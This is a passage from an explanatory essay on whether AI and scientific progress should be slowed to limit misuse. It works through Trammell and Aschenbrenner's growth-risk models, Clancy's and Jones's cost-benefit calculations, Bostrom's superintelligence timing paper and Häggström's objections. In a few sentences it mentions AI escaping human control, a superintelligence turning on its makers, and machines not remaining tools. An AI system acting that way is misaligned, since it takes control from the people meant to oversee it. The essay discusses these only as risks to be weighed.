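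Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states where feasible. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second could need government help because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he recognized compliance with the third would be hard to check. President Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

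The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's hope that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He still insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He had moved from supporting a slight slowdown to supporting a deliberate one, but had not accepted that the democracies could stop.

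How a slowdown would affect misuse depends heavily on who slows down. If only the leading closed developers paused, open-weight developers, who trail them by four to ten months, could catch up within a year. The next dangerous capability might then appear first in a model that anyone could download, leaving no time to adapt before attackers could use it. Open-weight developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because some of them learn from the leaders' models, but a pause that excluded them would still be a poor way to keep new capabilities from attackers.

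### Why faster progress might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner question the assumption behind most calls for delay that halting technological development is safe. They distinguish two kinds of danger. State risk builds up for as long as a level of technology lasts, like the risk of war in a world with nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from the change itself, like the risk that a new experiment goes wrong.

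Their simplest model contains only state risk. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate. Technology passes through every level once, so the total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the hazard at that level, the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA,

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of levels reduces the risk from that range.

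Suppose humanity takes 100 years to cross a range of levels of technology, with a 0.1% risk of destroying itself each year. Its chance of surviving the crossing is about 90.5%. If it crosses the same levels in 50 years, the chance is about 95.1%. If it stops halfway and stays there, the 0.1% yearly risk continues, and its chance of survival falls below one half after about 700 years and keeps falling.

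This holds even when technology becomes more dangerous before it becomes safer. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for 50 years, 0.3% a year for the next 50, and zero after that. The chance of surviving the century is 81.9%. At twice the speed, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 90.5%. But the faster path reaches the more dangerous stage sooner, so the chance of surviving the first 50 years is 90.5%, compared with 95.1% on the slower path. In this model, concern for the near future can justify slowing down even though speed improves the chance of long-term survival.

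There are two important exceptions. First, if the hazard never falls far enough for permanent survival to be possible, speeding up temporarily doesn't change the eventual outcome and may bring it sooner. Second, the model assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger more than changing the pace of research as a whole.

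The argument is also much stronger against stopping for good than against a short pause. In one of their simulations, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year halt would lower it by less than 0.1 points. The halt would be worthwhile if people used the year to cut all later risk by even a quarter of one percent. If today's hazard were 1.8% a year, as in Sotos's pessimistic case, a year's delay would lower the chance of survival 18 times as much.

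### Would richer societies buy enough safety?

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the effect of wealth. As people get richer, an extra purchase adds less to their well-being, while the life they stand to lose becomes more valuable, so they should become willing to give up more consumption for safety. A rich society can afford to restrict dangerous technologies that a poor one accepts because it needs the income.

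The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve". A Kuznets curve describes something that rises and then falls as countries grow richer, as some kinds of pollution have. In the simulation, the hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before society starts spending to reduce it, and then declines. Faster growth brings the decline forward. The prospect of a richer future can also make people more careful now, because they have more to lose.

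Aschenbrenner's *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress, argues that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but "not advanced enough to care sufficiently about safety", and that stagnation would leave it in that condition.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard in their main model falls fast enough to allow permanent survival, and if it is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain. They use 1.5, a central estimate in economics. But such estimates come from ordinary choices about saving and risk, and may not describe how societies treat threats to everyone.

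For misuse, the model's more important assumption is that, when technology advances, a society can lower the hazard by holding its consumption constant and spending all the new wealth on safety. If it can't, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. In the case of attackers, this means that protection must not become hopelessly more expensive than attack. The assumption is easier to accept for a disease that clean air and respirators can stop than for an "easy nuke".

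Governments would also have to spend the money well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this figure omits a great deal, such as the cost of regulations and efforts to prevent smaller disasters. But they acknowledge an argument that the world's response to these risks is far from what a sensible planner would choose, and that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result.

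Rivalry is one reason for bad policy, because it may lead people to spend their wealth on something other than safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, observed that a country afraid of conquest may spend on war and dangerous technology however rich it is. AI companies face a milder form of the same pressure when safeguards drive customers away.

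### When the danger comes from progress itself

Speed has a different effect on transition risk. The economist Charles Jones has compared technological development to Russian roulette, in which each advance carries some chance of disaster. If that chance doesn't depend on how fast people proceed, hurrying only brings the same dangers sooner. Stopping for good would avoid the dangers of further advances, but slowing down would only delay them.

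Some experiments may be more dangerous when people rush them or run many at once. In the model, the yearly hazard from progress is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total transition risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces even transition risk.

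Real technologies carry both state risk and transition risk, and the best speed depends on the mixture. The table compares two hypothetical cases for the same stretch of progress. In both, ζ is 2 and state risk adds 0.10 to the cumulative risk at today's speed. Transition risk adds 0.05 at that speed in one case and 0.40 in the other.

| Speed compared with today | Chance of survival with low transition risk | Chance of survival with high transition risk |
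|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 66% | 61% |
| Half | 80% | 67% |
| The same | 86% | 61% |
| Double | 86% | 43% |

The safest speed is about 1.4 times today's in the first case and half of today's in the second. Neither case supports slowing down indefinitely, because state risk would then grow without limit.

In the previous version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that concern for survival should typically favour speeding up. In the abstract of the latest version, published a year later in December 2025, they write that the rate of progress that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress would make people both richer and safer. In a further passage, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that the safest rate may be finite when experiments become more dangerous at higher speed, but stays above zero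 as long as there is any state risk.

2PM goes further and treats the paper as a case against slowing down, but the safest speed could be above zero and still slower than today's. The paper rules out permanent stagnation as a route to safety in a world that is already dangerous. It can't show whether AI companies are now going too fast, because nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from existing technology and how much from haste.

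### If defences take a fixed number of years

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not model the time defenders need after each new threat. The following extension of their argument to misuse is not theirs, but it resembles their example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances.

Suppose twenty dangerous capabilities will appear, and people need five years to build a defence against each. Until its defence is ready, each capability adds 0.1% a year to the hazard. If a new one appears every five years, one is always undefended, and the chance of surviving all twenty is about 90.5%. If progress is twice as fast, a new one appears every two and a half years, and two are usually undefended at once. The dangerous period is half as long but each year is twice as dangerous, so the chance of survival is still about 90.5%. In the simple model, the same acceleration raised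 it to 95.1%.

The result is worse if the same people have to build every defence. If they could work on only one at a time, new gaps would open twice as fast as they could close old ones. Two and a half years after the twentieth capability appeared, ten gaps would still be open. The chance of surviving until the last one closed would be about 56%. Volunteers who maintain open-source software faced a small version of this backlog in 2026.

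How much of this applies depends on what delays defenders. A vaccine trial has to wait for side effects to appear, a factory takes time to build, and a hospital may replace its equipment only once a decade. More intelligence shortens those delays only partly, but it shortens others a great deal. AI can already write software fixes within minutes, for example. *Existential risk and economic growth*, another discussion of the early draft, mentions a related argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, so if growth puts more people to work on both, unsafe AI speeds up more.

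Some gaps between a threat and its defence can't close until somebody invents something new, and for those faster progress is better. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for eighty years, and there is still no reliable defence against them. If the missing defence depends on more advanced technology, the simple model applies again and people should want to develop that technology quickly.

A general slowdown would also lengthen the adaptation buffer. If open-weight developers trail the leaders by six months' worth of progress, halving everyone's speed would stretch that lag to a year. A defence that takes nine months to build would then be ready before open-weight developers caught up, rather than three months after, but one that takes five years would still be four years late instead of four and a half. A modest slowdown therefore helps most where defenders are already nearly fast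 enough, as in much of software.

### Does the danger fall after a singularity?

The case for hurrying depends on it leading to a safer future. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that superintelligence could make the future safer by helping people manage other dangerous technologies. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and engineered diseases carry another 10% if people face them without its help. The chance of survival is 90% if superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from engineered diseases, but 81% if it comes afterwards.

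A machine that far surpassed human scientists might design protection against diseases nobody had yet made, find and repair nearly every flaw in the world's software, and detect preparations for an attack. It might also verify compliance with treaties that governments now refuse to sign because they don't trust each other. These abilities would address most of the weaknesses in today's restrictions and defences, but some of them would also enable whoever controlled the machine to establish a permanent tyranny.

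The opposite view is that superintelligence would make destruction easier. Aschenbrenner himself took this view seriously in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, he thought the main danger was that superintelligence would give many people cheap access to new means of mass destruction, and he warned that an international race through the intelligence explosion would create extreme risks. This is compatible with his paper, in which the hazard can rise steeply before it falls. But a technology that can produce new weapons as readily as new protections does not guarantee that the hazard will fall.

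Safety would depend largely on how many people could use a superintelligence. If everyone had an obedient one, murderers would too, and safety would depend on whether defence was easier than attack with the most advanced technology, which nobody can measure today. If only a few governments or companies had one, they could stop most private attackers, but everyone else would have to trust them. Neither case would arise if Vinge was right that such machines would not remain tools.

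Thorstad doubts that a period of peril must end. Some people expect humanity's wisdom to catch up with its technology, but their hope is not evidence that it will. Settlements on distant planets, which others expect to protect the species, would survive an asteroid that struck the Earth, but they might take centuries to become self-sufficient, and travellers could carry a disease to them.

Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument that the peril will end, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. But he objected that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft the danger came from consumption, so a rich society could reduce it by consuming less. The most worrying dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology, which might continue even if people consumed less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since rebuilt the model so that technology raises the hazard directly, and they believe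 it withstands his criticism. The new model does answer that objection, but it still assumes that money can buy enough safety, which is a large part of what Thorstad doubts.

How much humanity would gain from haste depends on how far superintelligence would reduce the risk of extinction, which is in doubt. Suppose that risk is 0.5% a year until superintelligence arrives. If it then fell to zero, getting superintelligence in 10 years instead of 20 would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years from 90.5% to 95.1%. If it fell only to 0.1% a year, arriving 10 years earlier would raise the chance from 34% to 35%.

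## Do the benefits justify the risk?

The research that might arm an attacker also cures diseases and raises incomes, so someone could accept every premise of the argument about misuse and still think the risk is worth taking. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much risk the benefits justify.

### What people stand to gain

Between 1970 and 2019, world life expectancy rose from 56 years to almost 73, and output per person nearly tripled after inflation, from about $5,800 to $16,600 a year. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) estimates that science accounts for about 56% of the gain in life expectancy, including its indirect effect through economic growth. On that basis, a year of research eventually adds about ten weeks to the average life, and 0.25% to incomes in every later year.

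These figures depend on rough judgements, such as Clancy's guess that pausing science for a year would reduce a year's technological progress by a quarter. The benefits also arrive slowly. He assumes it takes 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in the richest countries, and another 54 for it to reach the average person in the world.

Science also protects people from natural dangers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy cites, biosecurity experts estimated an 8% chance that, by 2100, a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, while superforecasters estimated 3.6%. Both groups thought an engineered pathogen was only slightly more likely to do so. Giving up biological research that might help an attacker would therefore weaken protection against non-engineered pathogens, a danger of similar size.

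Amodei expects AI to deliver far more, and far sooner. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a century of scientific progress in a decade, as the mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead!* Amodei predicted that AI would make it possible to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. These are forecasts by the head of a company that sells AI, and no technology has ever done anything comparable. The benefits also depend on how quickly new treatments spread. If AI did not shorten Clancy's 54 years, most people alive today would die before the treatments reached the average person.

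### Clancy's model of science that people can abuse

Clancy, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared a world where science continues as usual with one where it pauses for a year. He assumed that biology will eventually enter a "time of perils", in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. A pause delays both the benefits of science and the start of that period by a year.

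He introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. Let d be the extra chance each year that a person dies from an engineered disease once the dangerous period begins. Another year of science exposes the child to one more year of that risk. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits come too late for the child, but the grandchild's life is about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. The expected loss equals the benefit when 2d is 0.386%, or d is about 0.2%.

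His full model adds the long delays, diminishing gains in life expectancy, and a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. These lower the break-even value of d to 0.13%. At today's population, that would be about 10.6 million extra deaths a year, close to the worldwide toll of COVID-19 in 2021.

Clancy estimated the actual danger using the tournament's forecasts from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts, who had debated one another before giving their final answers. The forecasters did not name a date for the time of perils, so he inferred from their answers that it would begin around 2037 or 2038. Moving the date made little difference to his results.

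| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10% |
| Extra yearly deaths in the time of perils, at today's population | About 170,000 | About 3.1 million |
| Yearly risk of extinction in the time of perils | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Good done by $1 of science, ignoring extinction, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times as much | 48 times as much |
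| Value of the long-run future above which faster science does net harm | About 19,000 years of today's world welfare | About 95 years |

If civilization is sure to survive, science still looks like an excellent investment even under the experts' forecasts, which lower its estimated value from 69 times that of the cash gift to 48 times.

The possibility of extinction changes this because it puts the whole future at stake. In Clancy's model, using the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth roughly 11 days of the present world population's well-being, after allowing for the delays and the uncertainty. That benefit outweighs a 1-in-625,000 chance of extinction unless the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of life at today's level. With the experts' estimate of 1 in 4,375, the threshold falls to about a century. A version of the model with more optimistic assumptions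 about health and population raises these thresholds to about 91,000 and 470 years.

A discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed, has a similar effect. Clancy considers a future much like the present, with a constant population and incomes growing by 1% a year. For that future, someone who accepts the experts' forecasts should favour a pause if their discount rate is below about 1.4% a year, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' forecasts should favour one only if their rate is below about 0.05%.

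### Which forecasters should one believe?

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters for three reasons. First, the participants who best predicted other people's answers, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments best, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Second, people who were pessimistic about AI were also pessimistic about unrelated dangers, which suggests a general disposition to expect disaster. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that a natural event such as an asteroid impact would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Third, specialists had a poor record. In a 2014 study, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their midpoint estimates add up to nearly three attacks, but apparently only one took place.

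Later results weaken the argument from track records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. If they expected capable AI too late, they may also have expected its misuse too late. But accuracy on short-term questions about AI benchmarks is weak evidence of who is right about human extinction.

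Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. If the experts are right instead, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made and a pause would come too late to help. If they have not, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would lower the risk by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

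A 6% chance is too large to ignore. Multiplying it by the experts' 1 in 4,375 gives about a 1-in-70,000 chance that bringing the danger forward by a year would cause extinction. This would outweigh the benefits for anyone who valued the future at more than about 2,000 years of today's welfare, unless faster science reduced the risk by as much in the other cases. Clancy acknowledges the problem but doesn't try to settle it by calculation, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies. This is sensible for most research, though he makes an exception for unusually risky work, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

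### How much risk is a richer life worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked more generally how much risk people should accept for faster growth. He was mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control, but his arithmetic applies equally to an attacker who uses AI. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones sees two worst cases, one of which is the power to kill everyone falling into the wrong hands.

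Jones starts from the value people place on their lives. American estimates put it at about $10 million for a 40-year-old who can expect to live another 40 years, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times that.

The rest depends on γ, the relative risk aversion in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. It describes how quickly extra consumption adds less to utility, a numerical measure of well-being, as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, the gains shrink so fast that well-being approaches a ceiling.

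In a simple example, people care only about themselves, death has a utility of zero, and consumption c is measured as a multiple of today's. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's level, utility is 6 + ln c in the logarithmic case and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. Both equal 6 at today's consumption. A tenfold rise in consumption raises the first to 8.30 and the second to 6.90.

A person should accept a one-off risk of death if the chance of survival times the new utility exceeds the old utility. The break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.30, or about 28%, with logarithmic utility, and 1 − 6/6.90, or about 13%, when γ is 2. The table extends the calculation to other increases.

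| Rise in consumption | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth, a result Jones finds unappealing. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 14% risk, because someone consuming as much as the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that wealth can bring.

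The contrast is just as sharp when the risk builds up over time. In one of Jones's models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. With logarithmic utility, it is best to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best never to start, whichever value of γ is right. Jones says he made up these yearly risks for illustration. Nobody can tell whether the true figure is nearer 1% or 2%, so we can't use the model to decide what to do.

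### Longer lives and later generations

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than money does, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. If the tenfold rise in consumption came with lives 10% longer, the break-even risk would rise from 28% to 34% with logarithmic utility, and from 13% to 21% when γ is 2. If it came with twice as many remaining years of life, the break-even risk would be 64% with logarithmic utility and 57% when γ is 2.

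Jones finds the same pattern in a fuller model, where consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI. When γ is 2, people should accept up to a 4.9% risk of extinction to raise growth to 10%. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept up to 29%. Amodei's hopes for medicine are therefore a much stronger argument for taking risks than his hopes for the economy.

Concern for future generations usually lowers the acceptable risk. At 2% growth, consumption rises tenfold in about 116 years anyway, so a technology that brings the rise forward mainly benefits people alive now, while extinction would prevent later generations from existing. If someone gives later generations nine times as much weight as the present one, and expects them to be equally rich with or without the technology, the benefit stays the same but the loss becomes ten times as large. The break-even risk then drops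 from 28% to 2.8%, or from 13% to 1.3%.

Jones found that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens people's lives. If AI makes people infinitely rich at once but doesn't lengthen their lives, giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. However, Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it a century or two later, most of those generations would live longer anyway, and most of the reason for accepting a 91% risk disappears.

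### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom did much to make extinction risk a serious subject, so he surprised some readers when he defended a fairly early arrival of superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radically better medicine, everyone now alive will die too.

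His simplest calculation counts only people who already exist. They can expect to live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to their lives, the threshold would be 33%.

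The 97% threshold depends on valuing distant centuries as highly as next year. If people discount future years by 3%, one of the rates Bostrom uses for timing, the same method gives a threshold of about 44%. The 97% threshold also assumes that the danger ends after a successful launch. That may be reasonable for the one-time risk that a machine turns on its makers, but people could misuse the technology for as long as they have access to it. If attacks added 1 percentage point to each person's annual risk of death after a successful launch, life expectancy would be about 93 years instead of 1,400. The threshold would then fall to 57% without discounting and 26% with it.

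Bostrom's more detailed models estimate how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. If their work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, according to the formula in his appendix, which does not discount the future. At that point, another year of work would remove nearly two percentage points of risk, but about 2.5% of people would die while waiting, and roughly four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The best delay is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%.

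He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If nearly finished systems helped people make biological weapons during the pause, waiting would be more dangerous, so the best pause would be shorter.

Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's choice to consider only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and counting them would make taking almost any avoidable extinction risk look reckless. Bostrom says that he left future people for later work and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Häggström replies that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers may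 act on it before the rest appears.

Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He thinks most would reject a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some caution by making later years of life count for less. He takes the size of this adjustment from health economics, and it is large enough that a person would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But without time discounting, the adjustment lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

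Many people also care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as their children's future or the survival of the world they know. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a defender of the paper accepted this but replied that complicated moral questions may have to be studied one part at a time. That is a fair defence of the paper as research, but also a good reason not to use the 97% figure as a guide to action.

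### Who has agreed to the risk?

Nobody can opt out of a worldwide catastrophe the way a patient can refuse surgery. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who asks the passengers first, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people they may be putting at risk.

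Häggström acknowledges that medical informed consent does not transfer easily to large projects. If everyone had a veto, almost no important technology could go ahead, and if a majority could decide, some people would face a risk they had rejected. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Bostrom's surgery comparison suggests the reply that seriously ill people haven't consented to a delay either. The situations differ somewhat, because a delay leaves sick people with a disease they already have, while a reckless release exposes healthy people to a new danger. But a sick person who dies waiting for a cure still loses a great deal because of other people's caution.

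Misuse complicates consent because the attacker, not the developer, decides to kill. But a company that publishes a dangerous model still raises the risk for people who will never use it, including those in countries with no say over the company. The company is more like a shop that sells explosives without checking its customers than a surgeon who has the patient's consent.

In US surveys, more people have generally said they are worried than excited about AI, and many would like companies to develop it more slowly. People in much of Asia tend to be more hopeful about it than people in Europe and North America. Pollsters seldom ask what risk people would accept in return for longer lives or higher incomes, so the results are evidence of unease about the pace of development but not of a considered weighing of the risks against the benefits.

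### Unequal gains and dangers

People differ greatly in how much they stand to gain. In Jones's framework, poorer people should accept more risk for the same proportional rise in consumption, because each extra dollar matters more to them. When γ is 2, the average American should accept a 13% risk of death for a tenfold rise. Someone who consumes a quarter as much should accept about 55%, and someone who consumes twice as much only about 6%. Bostrom similarly concludes that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favours a shorter wait.

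This argument works only if poor people receive the benefits. A pandemic could reach them within weeks, but Clancy estimates that a new technology takes 54 years to spread from the richest countries to the average person. If AI made its owners rich and left a farm worker's income unchanged, the worker would have no economic reason to accept any extra risk. Sharing the gains widely would therefore make a given risk easier to justify, even without reducing it.

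The people who decide may also have unusual reasons to hurry. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An ageing executive who hopes for a cure, a fortune and a place in history has more to gain from haste than a healthy young person who wants grandchildren someday.

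### Acting on very uncertain probabilities

Some people try to settle the matter by naming the largest risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this number his "Faust parameter" and set it at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

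Expected values are hard to use when the probabilities are tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which seems far too many for one product. If the calculation includes 10^16 possible future people, a conservative estimate of Bostrom's, the expected loss rises to 10 billion lives. Häggström doubts that such calculations are a reliable guide, because with enough future people they would make it wrong to cross a street. He would rather require developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. But no one has a good way to show this for misuse, because the risk depends on what strangers will do years later.

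Some decisions don't require an agreed probability. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger, rather than whether they should accept it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even if future generations were given no weight. One percent is about ten thousand times the share of world output that Toby Ord thought was being spent on reducing existential risk in 2020.

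Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent them. They think arguments that rely on the distant future go too far for a democracy, because such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. People who disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely can therefore agree on a good deal of protection, even if they never agree on whether to slow down.

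### Should extinction outweigh lesser disasters?

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He notes that many people see extinction as worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for that view in 1984, when he compared a war that killed 99% of humanity with one that killed everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the first war would leave survivors who could rebuild.

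The choice affects which disasters deserve the most attention. By the superforecasters' figures, extinction accounts for about 8% of the expected deaths from engineered diseases among people alive during the time of perils, compared with about 59% by the experts' figures. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures and cares mainly about those people should worry most about pandemics that humanity would survive, while someone who agrees with Parfit should worry most about extinction on either set of forecasts.

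Many precautions reduce the risk of both survivable disasters and extinction. A respirator, for example, protects a hospital worker whether an outbreak would have killed a million people or everyone. The two concerns conflict more over how fast science should advance. Clancy's model supports faster science if the worst outcome is a series of terrible but survivable pandemics, even using the experts' forecasts. The case for slowing down depends on the much smaller chance of human extinction.
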